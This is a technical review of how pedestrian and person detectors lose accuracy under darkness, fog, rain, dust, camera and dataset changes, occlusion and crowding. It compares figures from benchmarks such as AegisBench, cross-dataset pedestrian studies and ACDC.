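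An unlucky training run could also explain the collapse, because training starts from random settings determined by a seed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD with two more seeds. At 1.6 stops, the three versions had recalls between 0.18 and 0.23, and at 4.5 stops all three had zero. The collapse was also not limited to one kind of detector, since three very different designs all failed.

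These checks do not show whether the darkened images still held enough information to detect people. Images darkened by 1.6 stops held at least some, because Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in the same HERIDAL images in which RT-DETR found none. For the darkest setting, 4.5 stops, the best evidence comes from retraining. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained each SARD detector further on copies of its training images darkened by 1.6 or 2.9 stops, but not 4.5. Recall at 4.5 stops then rose from zero to 0.12 for Faster R-CNN, 0.06 for RT-DETR and 0.19 for YOLOv11. The original failure was therefore partly due to a lack of dark training images.

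The side effects of the extra training differed between detectors. Averaged over the 24 altered conditions other than low light, Faster R-CNN's recall rose by 0.037, while YOLOv11's fell by 0.019 and RT-DETR's by 0.043. RT-DETR also lost 0.03 on clean images. Anyone who uses such training would need to test the detector in all the conditions where it will operate, not only in low light.

### Noise, gain and a check on real night images

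A loss of 4.5 stops darkens a daylight scene only to a dim dusk, so zero recall is surprisingly bad. The noise settings may explain some of it. On a linear scale where 1 is white in the original image, the strongest setting dims a mid-grey surface from 0.2 to 0.009, then adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.028, about three times the remaining signal. In a real sensor, a pixel that collects 1,600 photons by day would still collect about 72 after the same loss of light, and its signal would be about eight times its noise. AegisBench's darkest images are thus much noisier than the loss of light alone would make them. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not separately tested how much the dimming, the noise and the colour shift each contribute to the failure.

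Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, reproduced darkness more faithfully. They used raw files, which record roughly how many electrons the light released in each pixel, and removed electrons at random so that the noise matched a real sensor's. They darkened images of 500 well-lit people to a series of levels and tested a detector trained on raw images. With the camera's gain unchanged, the detector's mAP for people fell from 0.30 to zero at about 3 electrons per pixel. When they raised the gain to compensate, as a camera's automatic settings would, mAP was still 0.19 at 2 electrons per pixel.

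Raising the gain adds no information about the scene, so the detector failed at the lower gain mainly because the pixel values were much smaller than those it was trained on. AegisBench dims its images without compensating, so small pixel values may also have contributed to its result of zero. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Pais and colleagues' detector had real dark images in its training data.

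Pais and colleagues also checked their method against real photographs. They matched people in real dark images with well-lit people of similar size, then darkened the well-lit images to the same level. The detector had an mAP of 0.31 on the artificially darkened images and 0.30 on the real ones, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. When they dimmed the images without correcting the noise, the mAP was 0.33, so this cruder method would have slightly understated the harm from darkness. The real photographs alone could not show the effect of a wrong gain, because the camera had already set a suitable one. The detector's mAP on them was between 0.28 and 0.35 at every light level, which had suggested that light hardly mattered.

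AegisBench includes a smaller check of this kind. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran the YOLOv11 trained on SARD on 300 real night images from VisDrone, a large collection of drone images. The detector found 2 of the 759 people in them, and 4 after the extra low-light training. This agrees with the computed result, but darkness may not be the main cause, because the VisDrone images show lamp-lit city streets and the people in them differ from SARD's in size and surroundings. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run the detector on daytime VisDrone images for comparison, though they name this as the first check to add. If the detector found, say, 60% of the people by day, darkness would be the main cause of the failure, but if it found only 5%, most of the loss would come from the move to a new place and camera.

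### Silent failure

Altering an image can make a detector lose a person or draw the box in the wrong place. To find out which happens more, Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared the two boxes for each person a detector found in both the clean and the altered image, using a score that equals 1 when the boxes coincide. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the average score never fell below 0.78, even in conditions where the detector lost almost everyone. The other two detectors gave similar results. Strong blur on HERIDAL was an exception, as the few remaining boxes shifted.

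So most detections disappear, while the rest stay on target. An operator can see when a box has slipped off a person, but can't tell from the output when a detection is missing, because an empty street and a street where the detector misses everyone produce the same empty output. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this a silent failure, and it undermines the usual assurance that a human supervisor will catch the machine's mistakes. To catch these, the supervisor would have to search the whole video unaided, which is the work the detector was meant to save.

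Recall also fell more than precision in crowd images. Four of the models that Hasan and Peng tested mark the position of each head, and the added effects lowered their recall by 0.052 on average but their precision by only 0.013. The opposite can also happen, as when glare on water produces hundreds of false boxes.

For darkness, a cheap safeguard exists. A light sensor on the aircraft can warn the operator when the scene is darker than the conditions in which the detector is known to work. That sensor would give no reliable warning of dust, smoke or a blurred lens, which can hide people in full daylight. (Other methods of warning and repair have experiments of their own.)

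### Fog and darkness together

Michaelis and colleagues and AegisBench add one effect at a time, but fog at night is a common combination. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varied up to three effects at once on the 7,481 labelled KITTI driving images, choosing from fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. Each effect had nine levels from 0 to 1, which gave 4,201 distinct settings. The study tested detection of vehicles, so its method applies to pedestrians but its figures don't. Each of three detectors had to reach an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines recall and precision, and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

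A detector's capability boundary separates the settings where it meets such a requirement from those where it does not. The table compares the three detectors on clear images, at one combined setting, and over all settings. The combined setting has low light at its maximum and fog at half strength, with a visibility of about 130 metres at the 2% threshold.

| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, fog and low light | Settings that meet 0.65 (of 4,201) |
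|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s had the best score on clear images but was the only model to miss the requirement in combined fog and darkness. A buyer who chose by the clear-weather score would have picked the wrong model for foggy nights. But YOLO11s missed narrowly, and all three models would have met a requirement of 0.64. It also met the requirement in more settings than either of the other models. It qualified in 769 settings where Faster R-CNN did not, while Faster R-CNN qualified in only 28 where YOLO11s did not. A ranking on clear images can therefore fail in a particular condition, but this case does not show that the clear-weather score is worthless.

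When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict where a different detector would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the second detector's own measurements. Each detector therefore needs its own tests, but not at every setting. Li and colleagues' procedure measures a few settings, estimates the results for the rest, and next tests the setting expected to resolve the largest number of doubtful cases. With three effects, it stopped after testing an average of 69 of the 729 settings. In 188 of 190 trials, it misjudged at most 5% of the settings that passed and at most 5% of those that failed.

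### Clean scores as a guide to altered ones

Detectors that are more accurate on clean images also tend to be more accurate on altered ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared 61 general object detectors on COCO and found a strong correlation between a detector's clean score and its worst score under any added effect. Michaelis and colleagues found a similar pattern among versions of Faster R-CNN. Apart from blur, each effect lowered AP by about the same amount regardless of the clean score, so the stronger versions kept a larger share of their clean AP.

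Even with that correlation, all 61 detectors had very low worst scores, and they failed almost completely under some kinds of motion blur and under fog computed from the depth of the scene. The correlation is also less useful for choosing between good models. In three of four datasets, the model with the smallest error on clean images among Hasan and Peng's crowd counters did not have the smallest error on altered images.

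A model running on a small onboard computer can differ from the version its developer tested, because engineers often store its numbers with only 8 bits to save time and energy. Hasan and Peng found that this compression changed the relative loss under added effects by a median of 1.9 percentage points, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. It also changed which model did best on two of the datasets, so a robustness test should use the compressed version if that version will be deployed.

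### How closely computed weather matches real weather

Controlled changes to images make these experiments informative, but they omit parts of real conditions. In real rain, people carry umbrellas and pull up their hoods, the road reflects headlights, and drops settle on the lens. A program that draws streaks over a dry scene reproduces none of this, so it may understate the loss of accuracy. It may also overstate the loss if the streaks are too long or the noise is too strong. Most of these experiments do not test combined effects.

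The labels can cause errors too. If added fog hides someone completely, the original box remains, and the person is counted as a miss that no detector could have avoided. Hasan and Peng checked samples of their altered images for this problem and removed the labels of heads that an effect had cropped out or covered. They also kept the colour and contrast of their rain and snow within the ranges found in real photographs, but did not test whether the models' accuracy losses matched those in real weather.

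Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made that comparison for a related task, in which a model labels every pixel as road, person, sky and so on. They compared the scores of models trained on Cityscapes under the 15 effects used by Michaelis and colleagues with the same models' scores on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Scores averaged over all effects had a correlation of 0.76 with the real results. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone, but only 0.35 for fog. The set has no night effect, so they compared its brightness change with real night and found a correlation of 0.27.

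The result for fog may be weak because the fog in that set is a flat layer over the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Rendering that uses the distance to each object, as Li and colleagues' does, should resemble real fog more closely, but they did not test it in natural weather on new roads. Even a high correlation shows only that models which do well in computed weather also tend to do well in real weather, not that both reduce accuracy equally.

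Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on real images, where the losses were much smaller than the two-thirds lost on the altered Cityscapes images. On BDD100K, a collection of American dashboard-camera videos, a detector trained on clear-weather images kept 99% of its AP on images labelled rainy and 85% on snowy ones, and one trained on daytime images kept 72% at night. But many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road, with no rain falling, so the 99% is weak evidence that detectors work well in a downpour.

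## Tests in other cities and with other cameras

To see what happens when a detector moves to a new city, researchers use a cross-dataset test. They train the detector on one dataset and run it, without retraining, on the test images of another. Adding fog or noise to images isolates one cause of error but doesn't show the effect of such a move.

Some datasets are easier than others, so a detector's score on a new dataset should be compared with a local baseline, which is the score of the same design when trained on that dataset. One detector had a log-average miss rate of 11.2% on the German street images it was trained on and 8.8% on images from Los Angeles. The rate was lower in Los Angeles because those images are easier. The same design trained on the Los Angeles images reached 6.2%, so the miss rate of the detector trained on German images was 2.6 percentage points above the local baseline.

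### How the street datasets differ

The table describes four datasets, with counts from Hasan and colleagues and details from *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024). Caltech is the Los Angeles street video.

| Dataset | Source of the images | Training images | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | A car in Los Angeles, 10 hours of video | 42,782 | 1,273 |
| CityPersons | A car in 18 cities in and near Germany, three seasons | 2,975 | 19,238 |
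| EuroCity Persons (daytime) | A car in 31 European cities, all seasons | 21,795 | 201,323 |
| CrowdHuman | The web | 15,000 | 339,565 |

Caltech has the most images but by far the fewest people, because its video shows the same pedestrians repeatedly. Its images are 640 by 480 pixels, while CityPersons images are 2,048 by 1,024. BDD100K, the American dashboard-camera collection, covers more varied conditions, including bad weather and night, than any of the three car datasets in the table.

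The datasets also follow different labelling rules. In Caltech and CityPersons, every box has the same ratio of width to height, whatever the person's pose. Suppose a person 100 pixels tall has their arms outstretched. The rule might give them a box 40 pixels wide, while a detector trained on tight boxes might draw one 85 pixels wide. The two boxes have an intersection over union of 40/85, or 0.47. That is below the usual limit of 0.5, so the evaluator counts a correct detection as both a miss and a false alarm.

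People can recognise such collections by eye. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) showed 78 participants pairs of images from four datasets and asked whether both came from the same one. The participants were right 84% of the time. The researchers had selected the images, which may have made the task easier, but a neural network can presumably learn to tell the datasets apart too.

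### Pedestrian detectors away from home

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), by Irtiza Hasan and colleagues, made the cross-dataset test standard in this field, and their 2022 study extended it. The table gives log-average miss rates, in percent, from the 2022 study. BGCNet, CSP and ALFNet are specialised pedestrian detectors, and the other two are general object detectors.

| Detector | CityPersons, local baseline | CityPersons, trained on Caltech | Caltech, local baseline | Caltech, trained on CityPersons |
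|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 41.4 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 43.7 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 47.3 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 40.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 36.5 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

All five detectors lost accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and those trained on Caltech lost far more. Cascade R-CNN did best in these tests on both datasets, although BGCNet beat it on both when the training and test images came from the same dataset. The two use the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so it does not explain the reversal. Hasan and colleagues blame the design of the specialist detectors, whose developers had adjusted details such as the shapes of the initial candidate boxes to suit particular datasets.

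The most direct test of that explanation gave a mixed result. Hasan and colleagues compared two versions of Faster R-CNN with an older backbone, one of them adapted for pedestrians. When they trained both on CityPersons and tested them on Caltech, the adapted version did worse, at 21.1% against 17.6% (lower is better). With the datasets swapped, it did better, at 46.9% against 52.4%. BGCNet also beat the newer Faster R-CNN on Caltech. So there is stronger evidence that Cascade R-CNN transfers well than that general detectors do as a class.

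CityPersons and EuroCity Persons are much more alike, since both show European streets from a car at similar resolution. Even so, a Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons had a miss rate of 17.4% on EuroCity Persons, compared with 6.9% for one trained on EuroCity Persons. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall, the miss rate rose from 12.6% to 40.5%. But the detector trained on EuroCity Persons lost no accuracy on CityPersons, where its miss rate of 10.9% was slightly lower than the 11.2% of the detector trained on CityPersons.

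The distance between the two datasets cannot explain why accuracy fell in only one direction, because that distance is the same both ways. In the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the divergence and the joint error do not change when source and target are swapped. The most likely explanation is the difference in training data, as EuroCity Persons has about ten times as many people as the other dataset, from more cities.

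A larger dataset helps some networks more than others. Hasan and colleagues repeated the test with MobileNet, a light backbone meant for phones and drones. When trained on EuroCity Persons, it had a miss rate of 19.1% on CityPersons, about 7 points higher than the 12.0% it had when trained on CityPersons itself. The heavier network lost no accuracy from the same change in training data.

### Denser and more varied training images

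If varied training data helps, web images should be useful, because they show more crowds, poses and backgrounds than images from a car's camera. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN only on CrowdHuman, a set of web images, and tested it on Caltech. Its miss rate was 3.4%, compared with 6.2% for the detector trained on Caltech. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall, however, its miss rate was higher, at 11.2% compared with 7.4%.

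On the harder street datasets, the same detector, trained on web images, had miss rates of 15.1% on CityPersons and 17.9% on EuroCity Persons, compared with 11.2% and 6.9% for detectors trained on local images. Training first on a large, varied collection and then on street images similar to the target worked better. A detector trained on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of surveillance and street images, and then on EuroCity Persons had miss rates of 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech, although it had trained on neither. Human observers have a miss rate of about 0.9% on Caltech.

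More training data can also make a detector worse. CSP's miss rate on Caltech rose from 4.8% after training on CrowdHuman to 11.0% after further training on EuroCity Persons.

In *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the kinds of change. They divided several large datasets into training and test groups in four ways. One division contrasts sparse scenes with crowded ones, and another contrasts different surroundings. The detectors had no information about the test group during training. Existing training methods meant to make detectors work anywhere did not solve the problem. The researchers' own method did better by weighting training examples to break the link between people and their usual surroundings.

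### Newer detectors

These results date from 2020 to 2022. Detectors have changed since, but large losses still occur. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv7 on 6,000 images from either BDD100K or the German driving dataset KITTI. The table gives average precision for pedestrians at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

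| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.0 | 11.1 |
| BDD100K | 64.1 | 67.3 |

Both training sets had the same number of images, so image count cannot explain the asymmetry, though the number of people in the images might. The more varied dataset again transferred better. Bhowmick and colleagues started each network from random values. Most developers start from a network already trained on millions of photographs, so the loss in practice may be smaller.

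Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern with a Faster R-CNN that had such a start. Trained on BDD100K, it kept 68% of the local baseline on Cityscapes, with an mAP of 0.275 against 0.402. Trained on Cityscapes, it kept 8% on BDD100K, with 0.025 against 0.298. These scores average over all object classes that the two datasets share. (The paper's discussion reads its table in the opposite direction, but the table's labels agree with its abstract and with the KITTI result.)

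Hasan and colleagues also tested a transformer backbone, Swin, inside Cascade R-CNN. On the CityPersons baseline, it had a miss rate of 9.2%, compared with 11.2% for the older convolutional network. After training on CrowdHuman, however, it missed 10.1% on Caltech, where the convolutional network missed 3.4%. The transformer did better in one of their six tests with web-trained detectors. They concluded that transformers cope less well with large differences between training and test data, but they also suspected that their training settings suited the older design better.

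In later tests, training data appeared to matter more than architecture. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tested open-vocabulary detectors on three datasets of crowded or heavily hidden people, without training them on those datasets. On CrowdHuman, the transformer Grounding DINO had an AP of 26.6 and the convolutional YOLO-World had 17.7. On OCHuman, where people overlap heavily, YOLO-World did better, with 43.6 to Grounding DINO's 34.5. A third detector, OV-DINO, scored 2.2 on CrowdHuman when trained on one large dataset and 17.3 when also trained on a second, which links phrases to image regions.

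Training on the target dataset still raised Grounding DINO's AP substantially, from 26.6 to 53.6 on CrowdHuman and from 29.6 to 69.8 on WiderPerson, another crowd dataset. Part of this gain may come from learning how each dataset draws its boxes rather than from finding more people. Dense crowds remain hard even for detectors trained on them. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) cites a log-average miss rate of 38.9% as the state of the art on CrowdHuman.

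A small detector trained on local images can still find people better than a large general one. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) compared an untuned Grounding DINO with a much smaller network trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images, testing both on the same streets with simulated fog. Grounding DINO scored higher on average across eight classes (34.3 against 29.6), but lower for people (33.4 against 38.9) and much lower for riders (16.7 against 39.3). Cityscapes labels cyclists as riders, not persons, and a model given only those two words may separate the classes differently.

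### Separating the causes of a loss

The main weakness of cross-dataset tests is that they measure the total loss in accuracy but seldom how much of it comes from each change, such as a change in crowding, image resolution or the rules for drawing bounding boxes.

Mismatched class names, as when one dataset uses "person" and another "pedestrian", explain little of the largest losses. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by replacing each name that a detector gave with the closest name in the target dataset, as judged by a language model, and leaving the boxes unchanged. This raised mAP by only 0.012 to 0.036. The detector trained on Cityscapes went from 0.025 to 0.040 on BDD100K, still far below the local baseline of 0.298. The correction does not account for differences in how annotators draw boxes or in which people they leave out.

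Another test kept the location and camera position fixed. For *Constellation Dataset* (2024), Turkcan, Zang and colleagues filmed one Manhattan intersection from high on a building in 2019 and 2020 and again in 2023. They trained models on images from each period and found that performance drifted between the two. They attribute this to changes in conditions at the intersection, so a detector can evidently lose accuracy even at the location where it was trained.

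A cleaner experiment would film the same people in the same street with two cameras, or label one set of images under two sets of rules. None of the cross-dataset comparisons above did this. Their figures are best read as the accuracy lost between particular pairs of datasets, such as from Cityscapes to BDD100K, and they cannot be added up to predict the loss for a different pair.

### A different camera or viewpoint

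Accuracy depends on the resolution at which the network receives an image, as well as on the camera's own resolution, lens and image processing. On the Manhattan images, a YOLOv8 detector trained on data from the site had an AP of 87.4 for pedestrians and 98.6 for vehicles. Turkcan and colleagues then doubled the width and height of the images by interpolation, which adds no detail, and trained the detector again. The AP for pedestrians rose to 91.2, so some of the original shortfall came from how the network handled small figures rather than from missing information. Processing each image took 43.6 milliseconds at the larger size, up from 11.5.

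Those detectors had learned from the rooftop view, but detectors trained mainly on ground-level photographs do much worse from the air. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) tested YOLO-World-v2 on VisDrone, the large drone collection, and measured an mAP of 8.59 over all classes. Training on other drone images and adding a network module raised this to 13.9. The low scores are also partly due to VisDrone's labels, which use "pedestrian" for people who are standing or walking and "people" for those in other poses, a distinction the words themselves don't convey.

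Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tried to distinguish confusion between category names from failure to detect objects. He tested five detectors on drone and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories, such as ships and vehicles. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects, and 69% of its boxes were wrong. Grounding DINO found only 218 objects when its query listed all 80 categories, but 3,409 when each query named a single category present in the image. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between names is the main obstacle. But Grounding DINO still missed 96% of the objects with that confusion removed, so the view from above, or a confidence threshold set too high, must explain most of its misses. The results are not specific to people, who look smaller from the air than most of these objects.

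Some sites combine overlapping views from several cameras to place each person on a map of the ground. Moving or adding a camera changes the geometry the detector has learned. *MV2GF* (2026) addresses this by using a foundation model (a large network trained for general use) to estimate the three-dimensional layout of a scene from images. It did better than earlier methods on camera layouts absent from its training data, but an older method placed people more precisely on familiar layouts.

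Unlike a colour camera, a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so a person stands out only if their surface temperature differs from the background's. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is at 28°C. Against a 5°C wall on a winter night, the person appears bright. On a summer evening, the coat almost disappears against a 28°C wall, and the person appears dark against asphalt at 50°C. A detector trained on winter nights could therefore fail in summer, even with the same camera in the same street. A detector trained on colour images would also lose cues that thermal images lack, such as printed patterns and shadows.

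It is hard to find a reliable figure for how much accuracy a detector trained on colour images loses on thermal ones, partly because researchers tend to use the two together. *When Pedestrian Detection Meets Multi-Modal Learning* (2024) presents a single model that accepts several kinds of sensor. The *Stereo LWIR-RGB* project pairs a thermal camera with a colour camera to help label people in images too dark to annotate easily. Neither approach shows how many people a colour-trained detector would miss in thermal images.

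### Home accuracy as a guide

Buyers usually know a detector's score on a public dataset and want to know how it will do in their own city. For image classifiers, there is evidence that accuracy on one dataset is a good guide to accuracy on another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on pairs of datasets and found that accuracy in new conditions often rose almost in a straight line with accuracy in conditions like those in training. The relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues later showed that it can reverse on real data, so that the models most accurate in familiar conditions are the least accurate in new ones. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

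The pedestrian results of Hasan and colleagues allow a rough check of whether detectors keep the same ranking on a new dataset. A rank correlation is 1 if the detectors rank in the same order on both datasets, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It is 0.62 for the nine detectors that they trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, and 0.24 for the eight that they trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. With so few detectors, neither value is clearly different from zero. Even a perfect correlation would not show how much accuracy the detectors lose. When trained on Caltech, BGCNet had the lowest miss rate there, at 4.1%, but its miss rate on CityPersons was 41.4%.

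A small lead in the training cities is especially poor evidence that a detector will do better elsewhere. In a second experiment, Bhowmick and colleagues trained YOLOv7 on 8,000 BDD100K images instead of 6,000. Its AP on BDD100K rose slightly, from 67.3 to 68.7, but its AP on KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, fell from 64.1 to 49.0. The paper does not explain the drop.

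## Tests in real darkness, bad weather and crowds

Most of the pedestrian images in the cross-dataset tests show dry streets in daylight, so those tests provide little evidence of how detectors perform on a wet night. Photographs taken in real fog, rain or darkness provide some of that evidence, and they include details that simulated weather leaves out. But they test only the detector, so safety organisations also drive production cars at dummies on closed tracks to test the sensors, software and brakes together.

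### Five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, the American dashboard-camera collection. They then tested them, without further training, on ACDC, a set of Swiss street images recorded at night and in fog, rain and snow. Three of the detectors are YOLO models (the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), and the other two are Faster R-CNN and the transformer DETR. The table gives average precision for people at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

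| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.639 | 0.573 | 0.488 | 0.575 | 0.418 | 35% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.627 | 0.561 | 0.476 | 0.559 | 0.406 | 35% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.532 | 0.463 | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.311 | 42% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.312 | 37% |
| DETR | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.095 | 49% |

Every detector lost the most accuracy at night. Rain caused the next largest losses (21% to 27%), followed by fog (9% to 13%) and snow (1% to 11%). The fog images contain only 238 people, so the fog scores are the least certain.

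The ranking hardly changed across the five conditions. YOLO11m and YOLOv8m always came first and second, and DETR always came last. Faster R-CNN overtook YOLOv8n by 0.005 in rain and 0.001 at night, but a second training run could easily reverse differences that small. DETR's low score in clear weather suggests that the shared training settings did not suit it, so its large drop at night is weak evidence about transformers in general.

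Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of clear-weather accuracy that each one keeps, averaged over all conditions and object classes. Faster R-CNN ranks first, keeping 80%, while YOLO11m keeps 75%. YOLO11m is still more accurate despite its larger loss, so a buyer who chose by this ranking would get the worse detector. For people at night, YOLO11m has an AP of 0.418, against 0.312 for Faster R-CNN.

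Averages over object classes are misleading here too. The study's headline figure, a loss of up to 63% at night, combines cars, buses, trucks and people. It overstates the loss for people, because scores for buses and trucks fell far more. In fog, YOLO11m's mean score over the four classes was slightly higher than in clear weather, even though its score for people fell by 10%.

At night, the detectors missed many more people, but the share of their detections that were correct changed little. YOLOv8m's recall for people fell from 0.54 to 0.32, while its precision rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78. Faster R-CNN's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.39, and its precision fell only from 0.35 to 0.31. Vinaykumar and Kamasani described the same silent failure in altered drone images, whereas these results come from real photographs.

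YOLOv8m's confidence scores stayed well calibrated even when it missed two thirds of the people, because calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector draws. Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error, which groups boxes by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct boxes. This error never exceeded 0.022 for the YOLO detectors in any condition. It was much larger for Faster R-CNN, which went from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR, which went from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

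### Separating the weather from the place

Mahin and colleagues attribute these losses to weather and darkness alone. However, the clear-weather images are American and the others are Swiss, so each loss also includes the effects of a different country, camera and set of annotators. These differences may sometimes have raised scores. For example, YOLOv8n's AP for buses rose from 0.537 in clear weather to 0.656 in fog. Fog does not make buses easier to see, so either the Swiss images were easier in some other way or the 23 buses in them were a lucky sample. The study's formula counts every gain as a loss of zero, so such gains do not show up in the reported losses.

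ACDC also includes photographs of the same scenes in normal conditions, which would be a better baseline. Tests on those photographs would show how much accuracy the detectors lose in Switzerland even without bad weather.

Tests on day and night images from a single collection come closer to isolating the effect of darkness. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K's daytime images, and it lost 28% of its AP on the same collection's night images. The loss in the ACDC study, averaged over its four classes, was 50% to 63%. The two studies used different detectors and overlap limits, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that darkness may account for only part of the loss in the ACDC study.

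Even within a single dataset, day and night images differ in more than brightness. At night, fewer people are out, more of them stand under street lamps or in front of lit shop windows, and the camera uses longer exposures. A night score measures the combined effect of these differences, which is what a buyer needs, but an engineer can't tell from it which one causes the detector's errors.

Real images also have a labelling bias. In a photograph taken at night, annotators can usually mark only the people they can make out, so measured recall is too high because it leaves out anyone completely hidden by the dark. Altered images have the opposite bias because they keep the boxes of people who are no longer visible. Annotators can reduce the error in real images by using a second view of the scene, such as a thermal image or a daytime photograph of the same street.

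ACDC has no images of dust, though dust matters in dry cities and near collapsed buildings. *t-RAIN* (Marathe and Prabhu, 2023) used DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in bad weather that includes dust storms, to test a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's everyday photographs. The detector's AP for people was 82.7 in snow, 73.5 in rain, 73.3 in fog and 59.7 in dust. Dust was clearly the hardest of these conditions for this detector, but the loss in each condition can't be calculated without a clear-weather score from the same source.

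Marathe and Prabhu ran the same detector on bad-weather pictures that an image generator had made from text descriptions. Its AP was 62.3 in fog, 60.9 in dust, 29.7 in rain and 22.3 in snow. Snow was the hardest condition in these pictures, though it had been the easiest in the photographs, perhaps because the generator drew odd-looking or small people in its snow scenes. Anyone who had used the generated pictures to rank the conditions by difficulty would have got the order wrong. This result agrees with research on image classifiers, cited by Diet and colleagues, that found little or no correlation between robustness to synthetic changes and robustness to natural ones.

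### How datasets grade hidden people

Weather applies to a whole image, but occlusion differs from one person to the next. For a partly hidden person, the annotators of Caltech (the Los Angeles video) and CityPersons record two boxes. One surrounds the whole body as the annotator imagines it, and the other surrounds the visible part. The visible share is

visible share = area of the visible box / area of the full box

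Suppose a parked car hides a pedestrian's lower legs, and the annotator draws a full box of 41 by 100 pixels and a visible box of 41 by 60. The pedestrian is 60% visible and is excluded from the "reasonable" subset, which requires 65%. If the annotator had assumed slightly shorter legs and made the full box 90 pixels high, the visible share would be 67% and the same pedestrian would be included.

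This share is only a rough guide to how hard a person is to detect. Railings may hide a third of someone's body, yet the visible box still reaches from head to foot, so the dataset records the person as fully visible. The share also ignores which part of the body is hidden.

Datasets also define levels of occlusion differently. Dollár and colleagues call people partially occluded when up to 35% of the body is hidden, and heavily occluded between 35% and 80%. EuroCity Persons sets its thresholds at 40% and 80%. KITTI uses verbal grades, such as "largely occluded", which leave more to the annotator's judgment. Miss rates for "heavily occluded" people are therefore not comparable between datasets.

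Even within one dataset, the overall miss rate depends on how many people are hidden. *Occlusion for Free* measured miss rates on KITTI of 3% for fully visible pedestrians and 27% for largely hidden ones. At those rates, a detector would miss about 5% of people on a street where one in ten is largely hidden and the rest are fully visible, and 15% in a market where half are largely hidden. Scores for the middle grades also leave out anyone more than 80% hidden, such as a person looking round the corner of a wall.

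### How duplicate removal deletes people in crowds

Crowds add a difficulty that parked cars do not. The object hiding a person is another person, and non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes, can mistake the two for one. A short calculation shows how close they have to be. Take two people who appear the same size, and let *s* be the distance between the centres of their boxes as a fraction of a box's width. The boxes share a strip of relative width 1 − *s* and together cover a width of 1 + *s*, so

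intersection over union = (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

If the detector deletes any box that overlaps a more confident one by more than 0.5 (measured as intersection over union), it loses one of two people when their boxes are the same size and offset sideways by less than a third of a box width. In Caltech's labelling scheme, the box for someone 1.7 metres tall is about 0.7 metres wide at that person's distance, so the detector loses one of them when one stands behind the other and less than about 23 centimetres to the side. At that offset, roughly half of the rear person's body can still be in view.

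Raising the limit to 0.7 cuts the critical offset to about 12 centimetres, so the detector keeps many of these people. But two boxes on the same person often overlap by between 0.5 and 0.7, and at the higher limit the detector keeps both and counts that person twice.

This deletion limits recall even when the network proposes a perfect box for everyone. In a queue of 100 people, for example, if 15 pairs stood closer than the critical offset, the detector would report only 85. Lowering the confidence threshold would not bring back the other 15, because the software deleted their boxes for overlapping, not for having low scores.

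Detectors that work without duplicate removal, such as DETR and YOLO26, avoid this limit, but they still need crowded training images to learn when two similar boxes belong to two different people.

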